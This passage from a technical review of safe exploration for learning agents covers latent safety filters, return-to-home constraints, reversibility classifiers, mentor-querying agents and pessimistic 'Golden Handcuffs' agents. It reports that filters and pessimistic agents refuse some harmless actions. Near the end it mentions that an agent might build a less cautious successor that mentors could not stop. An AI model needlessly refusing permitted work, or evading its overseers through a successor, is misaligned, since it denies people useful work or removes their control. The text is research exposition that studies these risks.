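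Accuracy understated how serious this was. A simple classifier using the ordinary camera's encoding labelled 87% of frames correctly, mainly because most frames were safe. But the encoding provided only 22% of the information needed to determine whether the wax was too hot.

An encoder may discard information about a danger even when the danger is visible. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) studied a ball that moves through a maze with one randomly placed block. The study used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The world model encoded the two scenes in each pair almost identically, although the block was visible in the images, and the safety filter made the same decision in both scenes every time. As in the two warehouses,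 no rule applied to the encoding could have told the scenes apart.

The filter must then either miss some dangers or refuse some safe actions. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 900 safe and 100 unsafe actions fall into three groups, and that the filter makes one decision for each group:

| Group | Safe actions | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0 |
| B | 250 | 10 |
| C | 50 | 90 |

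If the filter refuses only group C, it misses 10% of the unsafe actions and refuses about 6% of the safe ones. If it also refuses B, it catches every unsafe action but refuses 33% of the safe ones. Refusing B is worthwhile only if preventing one accident justifies 25 needless refusals. A better encoder could split B into 230 safe actions and a mixed group of 20 safe and 10 unsafe ones. The filter could then refuse C and the mixed group, which would catch every unsafe action while refusing only 8% of the safe ones.

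Mootz and colleagues define the overlap as the share of safe actions that are in a group with at least one unsafe action, which is 33% in this example. They prove that a filter that makes one decision per group must refuse at least this share of safe actions to catch every unsafe action in the data.

They compared three encoders. For each, they also trained an ordinary classifier, which isn't restricted to groups, and set its threshold to miss about 2% of unsafe actions. The last column shows how often a planner using the filter reached its goal when the block wasn't in the way.

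| Encoder | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Dangers from the block missed | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model's own | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model's, also trained on safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder, trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, and the share of episodes ending in a collision fell from 48% to 7%. Lowering the permitted miss rate from 2% to 0.2% raised the share of safe actions the filter blocked from 16% to 28% with this encoder, and from 30% to 67% with the world model's own encoder.

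The 2% miss rate is an average over all unsafe actions. Most dangers in the maze came from the walls, so the filter on the world model's own encoding met the 2% rate even though it missed 15% of the dangers from the block. A developer should check the miss rate separately for each kind of danger. These results come from one simulated maze. The guarantee applies to random actions like those in the data, but a planner may choose unusual ones.

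### Which claims the substitutes restore

Neither substitute restores all five claims in the identifiability assumption:

| Claim | Image-text score | Latent safety filter |
|---|---|---|
| The set of unsafe states is well defined | No; captions such as "off the track and unsafe" set no exact boundary | Only as far as the people or programs that label the images agree on a boundary |
| Every entry produces a signal | Every image gets a score, but an unsafe state may not change it | Partly; it can recognise states that resemble labelled failures, and disagreement between networks can reveal some new ones |
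| The signal is immediate | Not reliably; the original danger score didn't rise before contact | Yes, and often early, if the world model predicts the failure |
| The signal is correct | No; it depends on the captions, the model and the camera position | Only if the labels, encoding and predictions are all good enough |
| The learner can tell the signal from other events | No; a change of scene can look like danger | Yes for labelled failures, but a margin that includes disagreement can't distinguish a known failure from an unfamiliar situation |

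## Acting when no label will come

A robot that has to carry boxes across the warehouse with the hidden cable needs a way to choose actions without learning which ones are unsafe. It could go only to places it can return from, ask an experienced person what they would do, or avoid anything unfamiliar. Each of these methods replaces the missing label with an assumption about where the danger is. They can also make the robot too cautious to do its job, or leave it dependent on human help.

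### Keeping a way back

A helicopter that crashes while learning to fly can't try again. Most exploration algorithms ignore this kind of accident because they assume the environment is ergodic, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) instead requires the agent to keep a good chance of returning to its starting state.

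Suppose the agent leaves its home state $s_0$ under an outbound policy $\pi_o$, and an operator recalls it at an unpredictable time $T$. The outbound policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_o}\big[\Pr\nolimits_{\pi_r}(\text{the agent reaches } s_0 \text{ from } s_T)\big]\ \ge\ \delta .$$

Here $\beta$ is the agent's belief about the transition probabilities $P$, and $s_T$ is the agent's state when the recall comes. If $\delta$ is 0.98, the agent has at least a 98% chance of getting home.

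The definition needs no list of unsafe states. It applies to whole policies because an action, such as crossing a weak bridge, can be safe once but unsafe if repeated. The return policy must also be the same whichever version of the world is real. For example, if only one of two doors leads home and the agent can't undo a wrong choice, it isn't enough to know that one of them works.

Checking this condition exactly is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by turning a logic puzzle into a map. Each clause of the puzzle, such as "A or B or not C", becomes a stretch of the road home with three parallel paths, and a path is open only if its part of the clause is true. The agent doesn't know which statements are true. It has some chance of getting home only if some combination of true and false statements opens a path through every stretch, and the original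 puzzle is to determine whether such a combination exists.

Planning with average transition probabilities is simpler, but it can overestimate an agent's chance of getting home. Suppose the only way home is through a gate that is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. The agent's chance of getting home is 50%, however often it tries the gate. In the average model, the gate opens on half of all attempts, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get home.

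Moldovan and Abbeel keep the average model $\bar P$ but add a negative correction to the value of every uncertain move:

$$\sigma_{s,a}=\sum_{s'}\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\min\big(0,\ P_{s,a,s'}-\bar P_{s,a,s'}\big)\big].$$

For a gate that is open with probability $p$, this is $-2p(1-p)$. If $p$ is 0.9, the correction is −0.18 per attempt, and the estimated chance $v$ of getting home satisfies

$$v=-0.18+0.9+0.1\,v,$$

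which gives $v=0.8$. The true chance is 0.9, so the estimate doubles the risk of being locked out. One of their own gridworld tests showed the same factor of two. The estimate is never too high, so a policy that meets the requirement under this estimate also meets the real one.

At each step, the algorithm uses linear programming to find the best return policy under this estimate. It then finds, also by linear programming, the outbound policy expected to yield the most new information while keeping the chance of return above $\delta$. The agent takes one step, updates its belief and plans again, with its current state as the new home. A permitted risk of 2% therefore applies to each plan, and the risk over all of the exploration can be larger.

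They tested this on a map of a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars. The simulated rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it couldn't leave. It measured the height of the ground from a distance, more accurately at close range. The table shows how much uncertainty about the terrain the rover removed in 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) | Planning time per step |
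|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that used the average model without the correction did just as badly, even with a 98% requirement.

These tests are also the best answer to the objection that the rule leads to inaction. An agent can always satisfy the rule by staying at home, but the constrained rovers explored more because they didn't get trapped. They could also see the ground before driving onto it, which helped. When Moldovan and Abbeel required the rover to be certain of returning, safe exploration of the Martian terrain was no longer possible.

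### What the way back leaves unprotected

The warehouse robot can return to its charging station through either passage, so the rule allows it to damage the cable on every trip. A delivery robot that knocks someone over and then drives home also satisfies the rule if "home" means only the robot's position.

A designer can include more in the home state, such as the position of every object. The rule then protects the box in the side effects gridworld, but it also forbids posting a letter or drilling a hole for a shelf. The designer has to choose which changes matter, and for a danger nobody has thought of, that choice is no easier than writing a cost.

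### Learning which changes are reversible

An agent that doesn't know the dynamics can try to learn from recordings which changes it could reverse. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes an earlier method, *Reversibility-Aware Exploration*, that trains a classifier to predict whether a move from one state to another is more likely than the reverse. If many recordings show a vase whole and later broken, but none show the reverse, the classifier can learn that breaking it is probably irreversible, even if nobody has labeled the broken vase as bad.

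*Learning to Undo* (2025) points out two weaknesses in this approach. The classifier uses a fixed window of time, so it can misclassify a change that takes a long time to reverse. It also applies one threshold everywhere, which a designer has to retune for each environment.

Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) add in *REVERSAL-BENCH* that a recording of an object lying out of reach on the floor looks the same backwards, because nothing in it changes. A classifier that judges only the order of states therefore can't distinguish it from a recording of an object resting harmlessly on the table. The classifier might still flag the push that caused the fall, because a fall looks different in reverse.

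Their benchmark replaces the classifier with a direct test. The program saves the simulator's state, searches for a way back to the starting conditions, and restores the saved state. This labels each state, but it works only in a simulator. A setting, $\rho$, controls how easily an agent can make an irreversible mistake.

In one experiment, a robot arm learned to move objects around a table without anyone resetting the scene. As the goals moved closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with an object out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. With a tray within the arm's reach, objects left the table just as often, but none were permanently lost. In a navigation task with an inescapable trap, algorithms designed for safety or for learning without resets also got stuck, including a Lagrangian method and the one from *Learning to Undo*.

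Even a small risk makes an irreversible mistake likely over enough steps if the risk never goes away. An agent with a 0.1% chance of making such a mistake at each step has a 37% chance of avoiding one for 1,000 steps and a 0.7% chance of avoiding one for 5,000. Shaik and Venkataraman tried a safety shield that steps in before such mistakes. The shield accurately predicted which states were recoverable, but it helped mainly where the agent could still steer around the trap.

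### Asking a mentor what they would do

In the earlier methods, people labelled actions as safe or unsafe, often before training ended. A mentor only has to show what they would do in the agent's current state, so they can rely on a safe habit without knowing why it is safe, as the drivers who avoided the cable did.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that sees its current state and either chooses an action itself or asks a mentor and takes the mentor's action. Each action has a payoff $\mu_t$, the probability of avoiding catastrophe (any irreparable harm) on that step. The agent never sees this payoff, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. The chance of getting through all $T$ steps safely is the product of the payoffs, and the agent's regret is the mentor's chance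 minus its own.

To use an answer more than once, the agent has to assume that it also applies in similar states. If $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, the assumption is

$$\big|\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))\big|\le L\,\|s-s'\| .$$

If $L$ is 2 and two states are 0.01 apart, copying the mentor's action from one state to the other adds at most 2 percentage points to the risk. The agent doesn't need to know $L$, but it must be able to tell how far its current state is from earlier ones. If a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray is harmless and a 3.1-millimetre spot is dangerous, the assumption requires a description of X-rays that places these two far apart.

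Similarity alone doesn't make the problem solvable. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that asks its mentor about a shrinking share of its steps will, in the worst case, almost certainly end in catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. For example, suppose an agent faces a million states, each a random number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, with no pattern from one section to the next.

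If the agent asks 1,000 questions, it has to guess in at least 90% of the sections, and about half of those guesses are wrong. With $L=1$, a wrong action causes a catastrophe once in 40,000 times on average. But the agent takes about 450,000 wrong actions, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 0.001%.

The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. An ordinary learning algorithm predicts the mentor's action and improves by asking the mentor at random times. Before taking the predicted action, the agent searches the mentor's recorded answers for the nearest state where the mentor chose that action. If that state is more than $\varepsilon$ away, the agent asks the mentor instead. The learning algorithm limits the number of wrong predictions, and the distance check limits the added risk from each wrong prediction to $L\varepsilon$.

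### How much help the agent needs

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn reward in a Markov decision process with irreversible changes, infinitely many states and no resets. The agent doesn't need to see its rewards either. The paper compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and then follows their own path, so if the agent falls into a pit that the mentor avoids, the reward it loses afterwards still counts against it.

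The proof splits the algorithm's lost reward into the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor does and the loss from choosing worse actions in the states it reaches. If the algorithm's total added risk over $T$ steps is at most $R$ for every kind of catastrophe that the similarity assumption allows, its lost reward is at most $(T+1)R$. The total loss grows more slowly than $T$ as long as $R$ shrinks toward zero as $T$ grows.

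With states described by $n$ numbers, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds are

$$\text{added risk}\sim T^{-1/(2n+2)},\qquad \text{questions and lost reward}\sim T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)} .$$

Both the number of questions and the lost reward are sublinear in $T$, so their averages per step go to zero as $T$ grows. For a million steps, the formula gives about 32,000 questions if $n$ is 1 and about 530,000 if $n$ is 10. Halving the share of steps with a question requires a run 16 times as long if $n$ is 1, but about 4 million times as long if $n$ is 10. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the growth is "only barely sublinear" when $n$ is large and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

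The risk shrinks with the planned length of the run because the designer chooses $\varepsilon$ to suit that length, so an agent that will run for longer is more careful from the start. A particular agent doesn't become safer the longer it runs, since its total risk can only accumulate.

The mentor has to follow a fixed policy from the known class and answer before the agent acts. The mentor can be imperfect, but the guarantee only compares the agent's performance with the mentor's. If the mentor has always driven over the cable, an agent that does the same has no regret, even though it damages the cable on every trip.

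Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications without one. They answer the worry about dependence by saying that the agent asks for help less and less often. That reduces the mentor's workload, but somebody still has to be on call for unfamiliar states. The later paper suggests that recordings made beforehand could replace many of the questions. It leaves open how an agent might learn caution without a mentor, for instance from accidents that are bad but not catastrophic.

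### Why exploring everything ends in destruction

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that an agent can't manage without a mentor just by exploring very slowly if it has to learn the best behaviour in every possible environment.

The agents here are assumed to be asymptotically optimal, which means that in any environment a computer program could simulate, they eventually act as well as possible from wherever they are. This is a weak standard, since an agent at the bottom of a pit meets it by doing as well as it can there. The real environment is also assumed never to offer almost perfect rewards forever.

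One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough, but he never tried it, so he never found out. Suppose an asymptotically optimal agent with the same question jumps three times and then stops, although it keeps coming across suitable roofs. It would observe exactly the same things in a second environment that is identical except that a fourth jump brings perfect rewards forever. It would therefore never make the fourth jump there either, and so never act optimally, which contradicts the assumption that it is asymptotically optimal in every environment. The agent must therefore jump again, and the same argument applies after each further jump.

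The agent must also try every other simple plan infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps coming up. If a plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has less than a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 attempts, and it will eventually make more. It can escape destruction only by losing every recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because anything able to act freely in the real world could find some way to destroy itself.

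An accurate cost signal wouldn't help this agent, because no matter how many times a jump had injured it, it would still have to allow that the next one might be different.

The proof has no time limit, so it gives no estimate of how soon the destruction would come. It also applies only to agents that must treat every simulable environment as possible. A designer who knows more about the world, or who accepts a less ambitious goal, can avoid the conclusion. For example, an agent that weighs the possible benefit of exploring against the risk may sensibly stop.

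Cohen and colleagues choose the less ambitious goal of doing at least as well as a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, lets the mentor take over when it expects to learn a lot from watching. They prove that the probability of the mentor taking over falls to zero and that Mentee's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

An approximate version of Mentee ran in a ten-by-ten gridworld where about a fifth of the cells contained a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than the mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents, and the mentor chose about 7% of Mentee's actions. But the guarantee doesn't cover everything Mentee does, and Mentee can still destroy itself when it acts alone on a mistaken belief.

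### Believing in a large possible loss

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) makes the agent careful when it acts alone by having it plan for the worst case among its most probable models of the world. A setting $\beta$ determines how many models it considers. If $\beta$ is 0.95 and the three most probable models have probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, the agent considers the first two. It refuses an action that works well in the first but would be disastrous in the second. With a suitable set of models and a high enough $\beta$, the agent will very probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event.

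*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) obtains a similar guarantee more simply, by changing only the range of rewards the agent considers possible. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward of $-L$ is also possible, where $L$ is large, though it never receives this reward. After a long run of good rewards in familiar situations, the agent believes it has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose.

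Suppose $L$ is 999 and a familiar action earns 0.9 per step. A new action promises 1 per step, but the agent gives a probability of 0.1% to its leading to −999 forever. The expected value of the new action is

$$0.999\times 1-0.001\times 999=0,$$

so the agent stays with the familiar one.

A mentor chooses the next action if even the best available plan has a value of −1 or less. If that plan has probability $p$ of receiving $-L$ from now on, its value is at most $1-(L+1)p$, so the mentor takes over whenever $p$ is at least $2/(L+1)$. With $L=999$, a probability of 0.2% is enough.

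The agent continues to doubt new events because its beliefs cover every environment that a program could simulate, with the weight halving for each extra bit of program. One of these programs imitates the real world until some event $E$ happens for the first time, then gives a reward of $-L$ forever. No experience can rule it out before $E$ happens. The argument is the same as in the proof about jumping off roofs, but with a possible disaster instead of a possible paradise.

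If a program needs $K(E)$ bits to recognise $E$, and

$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

for a certain constant $C$, the agent never causes $E$ until a mentor has done so. The designer doesn't have to know what $E$ is, because the same $L$ protects against every event that is simple enough. But the program has to recognise $E$ from what the agent does and observes, so damage to a hidden cable counts only if some simple pattern in that record picks it out. If $K(E)+C$ is 20, $L$ has to be about a million, and each extra bit doubles it.

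Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor on nearly all steps. To learn from the mentors, it sometimes follows a randomly chosen one for a while. Ebtekar and Cohen describe the frequency of this help as vanishing, but it falls slowly. With the settings in their theorem and a discount factor of 0.99, a mentor would still choose about 70% of the actions around the millionth step and about a quarter around the billionth.

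A larger $L$ also weakens the performance guarantee, because the bound on lost reward grows with $L^2$. If $L$ is a million, the bound doesn't rule out the worst possible performance until the agent has taken more than $10^{38}$ steps. The agent may do much better than the bound in practice, but nobody can run it to find out, because no computer can calculate its beliefs exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen hope neural networks can approximate those beliefs, and say experiments will have to show whether a useful balance between safety and performance exists.

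They accept that the method makes the agent less dangerous but more prone to inaction. The agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it may refuse a harmless action that no mentor has ever taken, including one that would achieve something beyond human ability. They suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if formal verification can establish that these mentors are safe.

This makes the agent more dependent on its mentors. A mentor must never cause the catastrophe, even after taking over in a situation that another policy created. But the mentor needs to know only one safe action, whereas the overseer of an Atari game had to recognise every dangerous one. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the same pessimism, and that a mentor who took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

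### What each method needs in place of a safety signal

| Method | What it needs instead | What it does when unsure | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a way back (Moldovan and Abbeel) | A belief about the dynamics, a home state and a required chance of return | Stays where it can probably get home | Damage that doesn't block the way home |
| Learned reversibility (the classifier in *When to Ask for Help*) | Recordings that show the order of events | Depends on how the agent uses the estimate | Changes that take longer than the time window to reverse, and harm that is reversible |
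| Asking in unfamiliar states (Plaut and colleagues) | A mentor on call, a known class of mentor policies and a reliable measure of similarity | Asks, and copies the answer | The mentor's own mistakes, and dangers that differ sharply between similar states |
| Mentee (Cohen and colleagues) | A mentor, and beliefs that include the true environment | Lets the mentor explore | A mistaken belief when the agent acts alone |
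| Planning for the worst model (Cohen and Hutter) | A mentor, beliefs that include the true environment and a level of pessimism | Chooses the best worst case, or asks | Harm for which the mentor has already set a precedent |
| Golden Handcuffs (Ebtekar and Cohen) | Safe mentors, beliefs that cover every simulable environment and a large imagined loss | Hands control to a mentor | Catastrophes too complex for the chosen $L$, and a successor without the same pessimism |
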